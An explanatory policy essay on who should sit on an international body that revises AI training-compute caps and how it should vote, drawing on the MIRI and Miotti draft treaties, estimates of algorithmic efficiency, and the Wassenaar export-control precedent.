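# Who should sit on an international body that revises AI training-compute limits, and how should it vote?

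## What a compute-threshold review body would decide

Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). An international agreement could limit how powerful AI models become by setting a compute threshold, or cap, above which nobody may train a model, or may do so only with approval and under monitoring. The agreement would also need a way to change the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. A review body, made up of one or more organs, would propose, assess and adopt these changes.

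No international cap on training compute is in force, and no body exists to revise one. Its membership and voting rules have to be worked out from draft treaties and from older bodies that revise technical limits in other fields, such as chemical weapons and the ozone layer.

Public proposals for AI limits that change over time have so far come from companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models better. He gave no starting figure or date. About a week later, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits that could change as safeguards improve, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of rival company Anthropic,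 sketched legislation to pace AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and recalled his earlier call for coordination between the United States and China. OpenAI's limits would not be compute caps, since they would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But like adjustable compute caps, they would require someone with the authority to change them.

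### What a cap counts

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI training processor that can perform 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. In a week at full speed, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore occupy about 5,300 of these processors for a week, and longer in practice, because real runs never keep every chip fully busy. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

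Compute appeals to regulators because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, a pattern known as scaling laws. A developer can also estimate how much compute a model will use before training starts, and the companies that supply the processors can check the amount without seeing trade secrets. Heim and Koessler still call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and they recommend using a threshold as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. A treaty that prohibited training above a cap would rely on the number much more heavily.

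Governments have so far used compute thresholds in law to identify which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to meet testing and reporting duties. A 2023 United States executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Each text made a single executive office responsible for updating its threshold, the European Commission in the EU and the Secretary of Commerce in the United States.

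### Why a fixed cap loosens

Algorithmic efficiency means how little computation it takes to train a model of a given ability. It improves each year as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g every year, and a cap C is just low enough today to keep developers from reaching some dangerous ability. After t years, developers will need only C/g^t to reach that ability, so the cap must fall to C/g^t to keep restraining it. At g = 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP must fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and about 1.1 × 10^23 after two. If nobody changes the cap, the effect after one year is the same as if somebody had tripled it at the start. Recalibration means changing the cap so that it keeps restraining the same level of ability.

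The review body needs a value for g, but published estimates vary widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute required for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by roughly a factor of 3 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), put the factor at about 6, with values from 1 to 50 depending on the data. Anson Ho, who worked on both papers, gave a best guess of 10 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay published by Epoch AI in February 2026.

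Estimates outside this series vary more widely. MIRI, a research institute that argues for an international halt to advanced AI development, estimated 16× to 60× per year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Gundlach's estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is at the low end, at 1.6× per year.

| Estimate | g, per year | A cap of 10^24 FLOP after one year |
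|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | about 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | about 6 (1 to 50) | 1.7 × 10^23 (from no change to 2 × 10^22) |
| Epoch AI | about 10 (2 to 50) | 10^23 (from 5 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^22) |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | from 6.3 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^22 |

The highest and lowest entries imply caps that differ by a factor of nearly forty after a single year.

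### Why the estimates leave room for judgement

Part of the spread comes from thin data. To calculate the figure of 6, Ho and colleagues (2025) first placed 179 models on one scale of ability, using the models' scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They then estimated how much ability rises with compute when the algorithms stay the same, using only three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Each family had four models of different sizes, trained with the same recipe. On average, ability rose by k = 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The algorithms of leading models added 0.297 units of ability a year at constant compute. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

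Taken separately, the LLaMA and LLaMA 2 families imply factors of 5 and 4 a year, and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. A committee that trusted only the two older families would cut a cap of 10^24 to between 2 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^23, while one that trusted only LLaMA 3.1 would cut it to 5 × 10^22, and competent statisticians could defend either choice.

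The estimates also measure different things. Gundlach's 1.6 holds training data and model size fixed, so it leaves out gains from better data, which Epoch AI suspects account for most recent progress. MIRI's figure covers the compute needed to match an ability that an earlier model already had, and it includes post-training, the further tuning that follows the main training run. The broader measure seems right for a cap, because a dangerous ability reached under the limit is a concern however the developer reached it.

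Some catch-up, however, comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets developers reproduce known abilities with less compute but does not produce more advanced ones. If a cap had stopped developers from building the larger model, they would have had nothing to distil. How fast a cap must fall therefore depends partly on which models existed before it took effect.

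The rate g is also unlikely to hold steady. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), whose first author is also Gundlach, reports experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The change accounted for 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute. The advantage also grew with the size of the run, from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI's account of the experiments. If progress comes in rare jumps, a cap that falls at the average rate will be too strict in quiet years and much too loose after a breakthrough. However, the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the results for modern scales are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

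AI systems that do AI research could also raise g. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether such research could accelerate itself without more computers or people, and it did in 49% of his runs. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for more of the uncertainty than all his other inputs combined.

Better data would narrow the range, but developers often do not publish how much compute they used. Few people can analyse the data that exists, and some of them have ties to the companies that a cap would restrain. Google DeepMind paid for the *Rosetta Stone* study, and two of its five authors worked there. Anson Ho led or wrote all three estimates of 3, 6 and 10, so their rise over two years reflects one group changing its mind more than three independent readings.

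### Measuring, recommending and adopting

A review involves three jobs, which one organ could do or several could share.

Measuring means establishing what has changed since the last review, including g and whatever a FLOP count misses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several gaps in that count: a model can perform better if it computes for longer when answering a question, distillation yields comparable models for much less compute, and fine-tuning typically takes under 1% of the compute of the main training run. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, while the preamble to the EU's AI Act would include later enhancements. The measurers would have to settle such points before they could compare one year with the next. They would also face false alarms. Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test whether their method could detect a sudden doubling in the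 pace of progress. Under realistic conditions it did so within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when there had been none.

Recommending a number requires a judgement about risk as well as measurements. C/g keeps ability constant, which may not be what members want. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only the upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. Societies may learn to cope with a given ability, or better evidence may show that models near the cap are harmless, and either would be a reason to lower the cap more slowly or even raise it. A lower cap also brings more small companies and universities under supervision and is harder to police. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that as compute requirements shrink, dangerous training could move to small clusters that nobody monitors, until limits on compute eventually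 stop working. For that reason, one adviser might reasonably want a margin of safety now, while another might conclude that the treaty should rely on something besides compute.

A recommended threshold has no legal force until an organ with power under the treaty adopts it. In the European Union, the Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold itself, through a delegated act, because the member states have already given it powers of that kind. States have not given any global body a comparable power over AI.

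### Members, voting rules and default outcomes

Three kinds of people could do these jobs. An instructed delegate speaks and votes as their government directs. For example, a diplomat might privately accept that g is 6 but vote against the cut because the ministry at home said to. An expert in a personal capacity is chosen for their knowledge and may not take instructions from a government or an employer. An example is a university statistician who would give the same estimate whichever country it hurt. The secretariat is the permanent international staff of a treaty organisation, such as an analyst who collects reports of training runs all year. Many treaties also use a hybrid, the government-designated expert, who is a specialist whom a government names to a technical committee. The committee's rules determine how independent that expert is.

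The voting rule can matter as much as the membership. A treaty might have 60 members, ten of which host nearly all the large data centres. A proposal to lower the cap could then win by 42 votes to 18 with only three of those ten in favour.

| Rule | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than half: 31 votes | Adopted |
| Qualified majority of two thirds | 40 votes | Adopted |
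| Qualified majority of three quarters | 45 votes | Fails |
| Double majority | More than half overall and within each group of states | Fails: 3 of 10 hosts |
| Consensus | No formal objection | Fails: one objection would be enough |

If the body adopts no proposal, a default outcome applies. The cap may stay where it is, for example at 10^24. It may instead fall on a schedule set in the treaty, say to 3.3 × 10^23, unless members vote to stop it. Or it may lapse, leaving no limit. Heim and Koessler discuss thresholds that move by formula, and they think regulators should be able to correct even those. A falling schedule shifts the burden of assembling a majority to the states that want a higher cap.

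### Three tests

Any design for a review body can be judged by its expertise, its legitimacy and its risk of deadlock. Expertise means that the people who set the cap can weigh the evidence themselves, including questions like whether LLaMA 3.1 belongs in the average, and are free to report what they find. Legitimacy means that the governments that must enforce the cap accept the body's right to decide, even when they are outvoted. A body of excellent statisticians could have the expertise but lack the legitimacy to get any host state to shut down a training run.

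Deadlock is a failure to adopt a change that most members or the expert advisers support. In the imaginary vote, 42 of 60 members wanted the lower cap, but the three-quarters rule, the double majority and consensus each led to deadlock. The harm from deadlock depends on the default outcome. If the old cap stays and g is 6, a developer who trains right up to it a year later gets as much ability as 6 × 10^24 FLOP would have given at the start.

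## Who decides in the published drafts of a compute-cap treaty

Researchers at MIRI have written one of the most detailed public drafts of a treaty with a compute cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen proposed articles, with reasons for each. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and developers could do smaller runs without approval. Models that already existed when the treaty began could receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

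The cap is slightly below the compute used to train leading models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues describe all these numbers as best guesses. They would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, which should slow the growth of algorithmic efficiency. But they expect some progress despite these restrictions, so the treaty needs a way to change its thresholds.

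### Two states and a technical body

Article III of the draft creates two organs. One of them, the Executive Council, starts with the United States and China as its only members. It sets policy, adopts the budget and approves short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. All its proactive decisions require consensus, so a proposal fails unless both members agree.

The Coalition Technical Body is the secretariat. Its staff would track AI chips, check how their owners use them, test models and recommend new thresholds. The Council would appoint the body's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall that person early. Either Council member alone could also veto the body's decisions.

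These rules give the Director-General some protection, because a recall, like any other proactive decision, appears to need both governments' consent. A Director-General who angered only Washington or only Beijing could therefore finish the term. But reappointment also needs both governments' consent, so a Director-General who wants a second term has a reason to avoid upsetting either one. A single, longer term would remove that reason.

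The draft has no provision for an acting Director-General, so if the two governments could not agree on a successor, nobody could change thresholds in an emergency. Also, only Council members contribute to the regular budget, so a government that stopped paying could cripple the technical body without casting a veto.

### A cap lowered for thirty days

Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and researchers find a training method that needs only a fifth of the usual compute. Developers who stay under the cap could now build models that would once have taken 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Article III lets the Director-General change a FLOP threshold at once if waiting would pose a security risk, so the Director-General lowers the cap to 2 × 10^23. The new cap lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and each member can refuse.

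| Response of the Council | Cap during the thirty days | Cap on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Both states approve | 2 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 |
| One approves and the other refuses | 2 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| Neither answers | 2 × 10^23 | 10^24 |

Article III does not explicitly restore the old limit, but once the emergency change lapses, the 10^24 cap in the treaty's definitions is the only one left. If members deadlock, the looser limit therefore applies after a month's delay.

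That month could be valuable if it gave the two governments time to study the evidence. But a developer could exploit the old cap soon after it returned. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors, or their equivalent, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 1.2 days.

The thirty-day rule doesn't settle whether a single government can end an emergency change early, or whether the Director-General can renew it. The general veto over the technical body has no exception for emergencies, and emergency changes last "up to thirty days" according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, so one government might be able to cancel a lower cap on day 1. Nothing in Article III prohibits the Director-General from announcing the same change again on day 31. If the veto does not apply during the thirty days, the Director-General could keep the cap down indefinitely against the wishes of one government,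 or even of both until they agreed on a recall. Negotiators would probably want to guarantee the full thirty days and require new evidence for any repeat.

A lower cap is also harder to enforce. The draft allows people to keep clusters of up to 16 H100s outside the monitoring system. Such a cluster would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but less than five months to reach 2 × 10^23, so the technical body might need to lower the limit on cluster size as well. The Director-General can do that for thirty days too, but the emergency limit would often expire before anyone had found the clusters it covered. Article V gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and move it into a monitored facility, but a more detailed timetable in an appendix allows until the second year for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

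### Proposing a threshold or changing it

Most recalibrations would not be emergencies, and the draft is inconsistent about who decides on them. Under Article IV, which contains the training ban, the technical body "may modify" the thresholds through the process in Article III. But under Article III, the technical body can only propose changes to technical definitions, except in emergencies. Under Article XIV, on revisions, it can make the changes itself, subject to the Council's veto.

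If the Council has to adopt each proposal, a government can stop a lower cap by not responding. It can't do that if the technical body's change takes effect unless somebody vetoes it. One determined government can block the change under either rule, but under the second it has to do so openly. That could make a difference when a government is distracted or its ministries disagree.

The commentary by Scher and colleagues supports both interpretations. Their notes on Article III praise a structure that lets the technical body decide quickly, subject to a veto. They argue in their notes on Article XIV that the treaty can withstand pressure to relax the thresholds because any such change needs consensus in the Council. MIRI describes the technical body as updating the thresholds itself, subject to veto. The emergency clause is hard to reconcile with that description, because an emergency change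 needs the Council's approval after thirty days and so would be harder to keep than an ordinary change that stands until somebody objects.

A clearer treaty could let reductions in the limits take effect unless a Council member vetoed them, but require both members to approve increases. That would provide both the speed and the protection against weaker limits that Scher and colleagues want.

### A veto over each training run

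A government that fails to get a lower cap could still limit training by refusing to approve individual runs. Every run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either side may refuse. Suppose China wants the cap at 2 × 10^23, the United States does not, and the legal limit returns to 10^24. Chinese inspectors could then reject every run above 2 × 10^23, including those in the United States.

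So between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the stricter of the two governments can usually get its way, which makes deadlock over the cap less dangerous than it looks. But American inspectors could retaliate by rejecting Chinese runs, turning a technical disagreement into a fight over individual projects. The approval requirement also applies in third countries. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need permission from both governments, and a dispute between them could stop its work.

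The individual veto does not cover runs below 10^22, which need no approval. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 6 a year, an unmonitored run just under that threshold could match what a 10^24 run achieves today after about two and a half years. At a factor of 3 a year, it would take a little over four years. The research ban is meant to prevent progress at those rates. If it failed, the treaty's safety would depend on lowering the monitoring threshold, and an ordinary disagreement between the two governments could block that.

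The technical body can also authorise exemptions from the limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe, and some exempt runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP. Either Council member can veto an exemption, so the Council might face many small decisions about who can exceed the cap, even in years when nobody proposes changing it.

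### Who would measure, and how often

The draft describes the technical body's work in detail but has no general rule on who may work there. It lists seven divisions, including one for technical reviews and one for research controls, and lets the Director-General create or close divisions. It does not require scientific qualifications, independence from AI companies or a mix of nationalities. A Director-General could staff the reviews division with university statisticians, former employees of AI companies or officials on loan from the two Council members.

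The research controls division is an exception. It decides which kinds of AI research count as restricted, and every party to the treaty sends a representative to it. But these representatives do not set the FLOP thresholds, and Scher and colleagues do not say whether they would act as independent experts or follow their governments' instructions.

Under Article XIII, officials of the technical body may test models from declared training runs, and the results inform any decision to revise the thresholds. The tests should show how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute can now be. But because runs above the monitoring threshold may use only approved techniques, a secret method would not appear in the tests until somebody broke the rules or tried it in a small, unmonitored run.

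The technical body must share everything it receives or produces with the United States and China. Other parties may learn which tests took place and may receive a summary, but the Director-General decides whether to disclose more. The Council must send all parties its reasons when it proposes an amendment to the treaty, but the draft doesn't require it to do so when it sets a new threshold. A government outside the Council could therefore have to shut down a training run based on calculations its own experts had never seen.

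The draft also sets no date for recalibration. The Council convenes a conference of all parties every three years to review the treaty as a whole. At the old pace of progress, an unchanged cap would loosen over three years by a factor of 27 if g were 3, and 216 if g were 6. Scher and colleagues chose three years rather than the five used in nuclear arms control because AI changes quickly, and they accept that the interval may need to be shorter. The conference also could not amend the treaty. Parties can send recommendations to the Council, which must consider them but may reject them.

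### Why only two states

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for the small Council. The United States and China lead the development of advanced AI, so no agreement would work without them. A small Council can also respond faster, because fewer governments have to approve a change. The draft models the Council on the much larger board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate.

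Their account of the AI race supports the choice of members. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Most of the time gained therefore comes from getting the two leaders to pause together. But by the same estimate, other countries would soon matter too, and a government that could undermine the treaty within two years has a fair claim to some say in it.

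Scher and colleagues expect that the Council may admit other powerful states, or states with particular leverage over AI development, but they leave the choice to negotiations, and the draft has no criteria for admission. Changing the governance structure requires an amendment, and amendments require consensus in the Council, so either founding member could block a candidate. MIRI writes that the Council would consist of the two countries "initially and perhaps ultimately". Each new member would also have a veto, so a larger Council might be fairer but take longer to reach decisions.

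Countries in the chip supply chain would have strong grounds to object. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC produces around 90% of those chips. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan would have a seat at the start. Taiwan might not be a party to the treaty, but Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear material. Taiwan would then have to enforce limits that China could veto, without having a veto itself.

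Members outside the Council would have little protection against decisions they disliked. The Council's amendments would bind every party as soon as the Council's members agreed. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It would also remain exposed to sanctions, and in extreme cases military action, if other states had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, which countries outside the treaty could not. This would give countries an incentive to join, but joining would hardly amount to consenting to each new threshold.

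Scher and colleagues would let the Council invite selected outside governments to its discussions and share sensitive information with them, but these governments could not vote. That may be enough for small countries with no large data centres, but it seems less likely to satisfy a country whose own companies had to stop training.

Even if everyone else accepts a Council made up of only the United States and China, either member could use its veto to hold up a new cap until it wins a concession on something unrelated. These two governments have the most to bargain over because they are rivals in trade, technology and military power.

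### A yearly conference without a voting rule

An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would have all parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Like the MIRI draft, it initially sets its prohibition at 10^24 FLOP. It also requires governments to regulate models above 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which MIRI's monitoring begins.

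Miotti's treaty states that the thresholds will have to change as algorithms improve, but it contains no voting rule for the conference or procedure for amending the treaty. The parties "review" the cap and "discuss" possible changes. The first conference would therefore have to agree on how to make decisions, and a government that opposed a lower cap could oppose any voting rule that might lead to one.

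The treaty also has no scientific committee to prepare the review. Instead, the parties promise to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which would study powerful AI systems and adjust both thresholds. The agency could lift the prohibition if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Miotti leaves its membership and voting rules to those negotiations. If the negotiations failed, the conference would have to set a threshold without an official source of technical advice.

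Each review would matter more under Miotti's draft than under the MIRI draft. The MIRI draft bans training above the cap, so lowering the cap would affect future runs. Miotti's also bans the deployment, possession and use of systems above it. Lowering the cap from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 would therefore outlaw existing models between the two limits, unless the parties agreed to exempt them. Companies and governments that relied on those models would have strong reason to resist the change, even if they accepted the scientific case for it.

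The two drafts also count compute differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, while developers often train with less precise numbers, which are quicker to process. A company could argue that its 16-bit operations do not count, or count for less. Scher and colleagues avoid most of this dispute by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher. A review body would need authority over such definitions, because changing them could loosen or tighten the cap even if the numerical limit stayed the same.

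| Feature | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Training above 10^24 FLOP | Developing, possessing or using systems above 10^24 FLOP |
| Oversight begins | 10^22 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP |
| Who recommends changes | Permanent technical body | No expert organ until the parties create an agency |
| Who decides | Initially the United States and China | Conference of all parties, later the agency |
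| Voting rule | Consensus, with a veto for each Council member | None specified |
| Regular review | Every three years, for the treaty as a whole | At least yearly, for the cap |
| Default outcome | Old cap stays, and emergency changes lapse after thirty days | None specified, so the old cap presumably stays |

A yearly review suits a fast-moving field better than one every three years, but it may still be too slow. Heim and Koessler have argued for revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). A conference of all parties could hardly meet that often, so it would have to delegate routine changes to a smaller body. Miotti leaves that job to the future agency.

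### Safety institutes instead of diplomats

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found little agreement on where regulation should start. The campaign group PauseAI proposed 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times Miotti's lower threshold of 10^21. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24. Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25. At a g of 6, the gap between 10^21 and 10^25 equals about five years of progress. Negotiators would have to settle much of this disagreement before a review body had a limit to revise.

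Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed thresholds based on "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk instead of a FLOP count. These thresholds would not become outdated each time algorithms improved. But someone would have to decide what counted as tolerable for each system, and governments could disagree about that as easily as about a FLOP limit.

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would use compute to decide which projects need close supervision. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced AI, would then oversee audits of the models and of the developers' security and management. The network could pause a project if it found the risks unacceptable, so the people with technical knowledge would also have the power to act.

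This arrangement depends less on getting the compute threshold exactly right. If it were too low, auditors would waste time on harmless models but would not automatically prohibit them. If it were too high, they could miss a dangerous model. The auditors would also need reliable tests, and Scholefield and colleagues concede that no one yet knows how to make tests that are both reliable and comprehensive. The United Kingdom's institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scher and colleagues use compute for a related reason: nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

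Membership would be a problem here too. Scholefield and colleagues list safety institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. A network of only those institutes would have more technical experience than a council of diplomats, but it would leave out China, one of the two governments whose cooperation Scher and colleagues consider essential.

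### Starting with smaller agreements

Scher and colleagues outline a gradual route to their treaty, which they do not expect governments to adopt all at once. The route begins with a joint declaration by the United States and China and limited sharing of information about AI chips and research. Next, the two governments would set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports every year and notify each other before training runs above an agreed size. Only then would they negotiate the prohibition on large runs and test ways to verify it.

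Even the notification stage would need a compute threshold, and better algorithms would make that threshold outdated too. The two governments could practise revising it at that stage, when a disagreement would mean only too many or too few warnings about training runs. Under the full treaty, a disagreement could leave a dangerous run legal.

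## Computer performance thresholds in CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments have been revising a shared limit on computing power for decades. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed through CoCom on how fast a computer could be before a company needed permission to sell it to the Soviet bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls, took over that limit in the 1990s, and its members have raised it many times since.

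The export limit applies to a machine's speed, in operations per second, while a training cap applies to the total number of operations in a training run. Unlike a training cap, the export limit also leaves people free to build and use fast computers in their own country. Governments use it only to decide which machines are subject to export controls.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in 1950. It grew to 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It had no founding treaty, and its members decided unanimously. National officials negotiated lists of weapons, nuclear goods and "dual-use" goods, which have civilian and military uses. Each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

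CoCom's members could also veto each other's individual sales. If a French company wanted to sell a listed computer to the Soviet Union, France had to ask the other members for an exception, and any of them could refuse. The veto over each training run in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would work similarly.

CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. In July 1996, the United States and 32 other countries gave final approval to the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to the US government's Federal Register (2002). Russia, once the main target of CoCom's controls, was a founding member, but China did not join. Under Wassenaar, members can no longer veto each other's exports. Each government decides on its own licences, and members exchange information about sales to countries outside the group.

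All members sit in the plenary, which normally meets every December and decides by consensus. Below it, an Experts Group reviews the control lists. The experts are national officials, often engineers or licensing specialists, who present positions set by their governments. A small secretariat in Vienna organises the meetings and handles the documents, but it does not test computers or recommend thresholds.

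### From a proposal to national law

In 2004, the US Departments of Defense and Energy tested high-performance computers and reviewed how the government used them. Officials from those two departments, State and Commerce concluded that the existing formula for measuring computer performance no longer worked. The United States proposed a new threshold at a Wassenaar meeting in April 2005, and the plenary agreed to it and to a new formula in December. The President reported the change to Congress in February 2006, and it took effect on 24 April, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls.

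The US government alone therefore made the measurements behind this proposal. Other delegations could bring their own analysis to the Experts Group, but Wassenaar had no independent body to check the American figures. When choosing a threshold, the officials considered the test results, the government's ability to control the most advanced machines, the speeds that countries such as China could reach without imports, and fair competition between manufacturers. Only some of these are technical questions, so a different government could have accepted all the test results and still preferred another threshold.

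The members also used manufacturers' projections of which chips would be in production by the end of 2007 to set a separate threshold for computer software and technology. This was a sensible way to avoid a limit that would soon be out of date. For an AI cap, however, the same method would mean relying on forecasts from the companies whose training runs the cap restrained.

After a plenary, each government has to change its own rules. Wassenaar asks its members to do so as soon as possible but cannot compel them. In the United States, a 1997 law requires the President to report to Congress 60 days before changing the computer threshold for exports to a large group of countries. That requirement delayed the increase that members agreed to in December 2009. According to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010), the government put many of that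 year's other changes into law but left the computer threshold until the President had reported. The report went to Congress in February 2011, and the new threshold took effect that June, eighteen months after the plenary.

Governments have reason to avoid such gaps. Export controls work best when all countries apply the same ones promptly, as the Federal Register's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011) argued in explaining why the government had not first asked for public comment. Manufacturers lose sales when their own country is slow to loosen its rules, and they can lose customers to manufacturers in a country that is slow to tighten them.

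The table lists the main threshold for digital computers in US law over time. The first value dates from the mid-1990s, soon after CoCom ended. Governments measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) until 2006, then switched to weighted teraflops (WT).

| Wassenaar members agreed | In force in US law | Threshold | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Until 1998 | 260 MTOPS | – |
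| – | From 1998 | 2,000 MTOPS | – |
| – | Until March 2002 | 6,500 MTOPS | – |
| December 2000 | March 2002 | 28,000 MTOPS | 15 months |
| – | Until April 2006 | 190,000 MTOPS | – |
| December 2005 | April 2006 | 0.75 WT | 4 months |
| December 2009 | June 2011 | 1.5 WT | 18 months |
| December 2011 | July 2012 | 3 WT | 7 months |
| December 2013 | August 2014 | 8 WT | 9 months |
| December 2015 | September 2016 | 12.5 WT | 9 months |
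| – | Until March 2023 | 29 WT | – |
| December 2021 | March 2023 | 70 WT | 15 months |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017) revised the US computer entry again in September 2017, and the threshold had reached 29 WT before the 2021 plenary.

The seven changes with known dates took an average of about eleven months to get from the plenary into US law. Delays like that would be too long for an AI treaty. If a lower cap took fifteen months to reach national law, developers training up to the old cap could by then get about four times as much from the same compute if g were 3, and more than nine times as much if g were 6. Negotiators could avoid this delay by requiring governments to pass laws in advance that automatically adopt whatever number the review body sets.

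A single revision can also require many smaller ones. When the United States adopted the 28,000 MTOPS threshold in 2002, it also had to raise the limits for reporting exports and for supplying international inspectors. Officials sometimes missed one. In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security found that a rule on notifying Congress still exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less. The main threshold had passed that level in 1998, so for eight years the exemption had covered no computer controlled for its speed. That mistake was harmless, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has linked limits for banned runs, monitored runs and unregistered chip clusters, and failing to update one could leave a gap that developers could use.

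### Two ways to measure a computer

Until 2006, governments rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). CTP estimated, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), how many operations of various kinds a machine could carry out. By the early 2000s, CTP had become a poor guide to which computers mattered for national security.

One problem was that CTP counted operations on short numbers, those with few digits. Makers of cheap processors had added circuits that did these operations in bulk for video and sound. The circuits did little for scientific work such as weapons simulation, but they could double a machine's apparent ability to do it. CTP also did not distinguish ordinary processors from vector processors, which apply one operation to a long row of numbers at once. Vector machines were more useful for some of the most sensitive research, and the formula arguably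 understated their performance.

The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only operations on long, 64-bit numbers and gives vector processors more weight. If V is a computer's peak rate from vector processors and N is its peak rate from other processors, both in trillions of operations per second, then

APP = 0.9V + 0.3N

A vector machine with a peak of one trillion operations a second scores 0.9 WT, above the 2006 threshold of 0.75. An ordinary machine with the same peak scores 0.3 WT and would have needed a peak of 2.5 trillion to reach the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the 0.3 as a rough approximation, based on how the two types of machine compared across a range of applications.

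People had suggested alternatives to CTP since 1999. Some wanted simply to count processors, and others wanted to include the speed of memory or of the connections between a computer's parts. Officials rejected these ideas because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. The members changed the formula at a single plenary, but only about six years after the search for a better one began.

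Clusters caused a deeper problem because a buyer could build a powerful computer by networking many ordinary machines, without importing a powerful one. Chinese clusters of this kind had already appeared on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. US rules prohibited exporters from using a licence exemption for computers if they knew that the buyer would combine the machines into a system faster than the exemption allowed. But a seller might not know what a buyer planned to do with a large order of standard servers.

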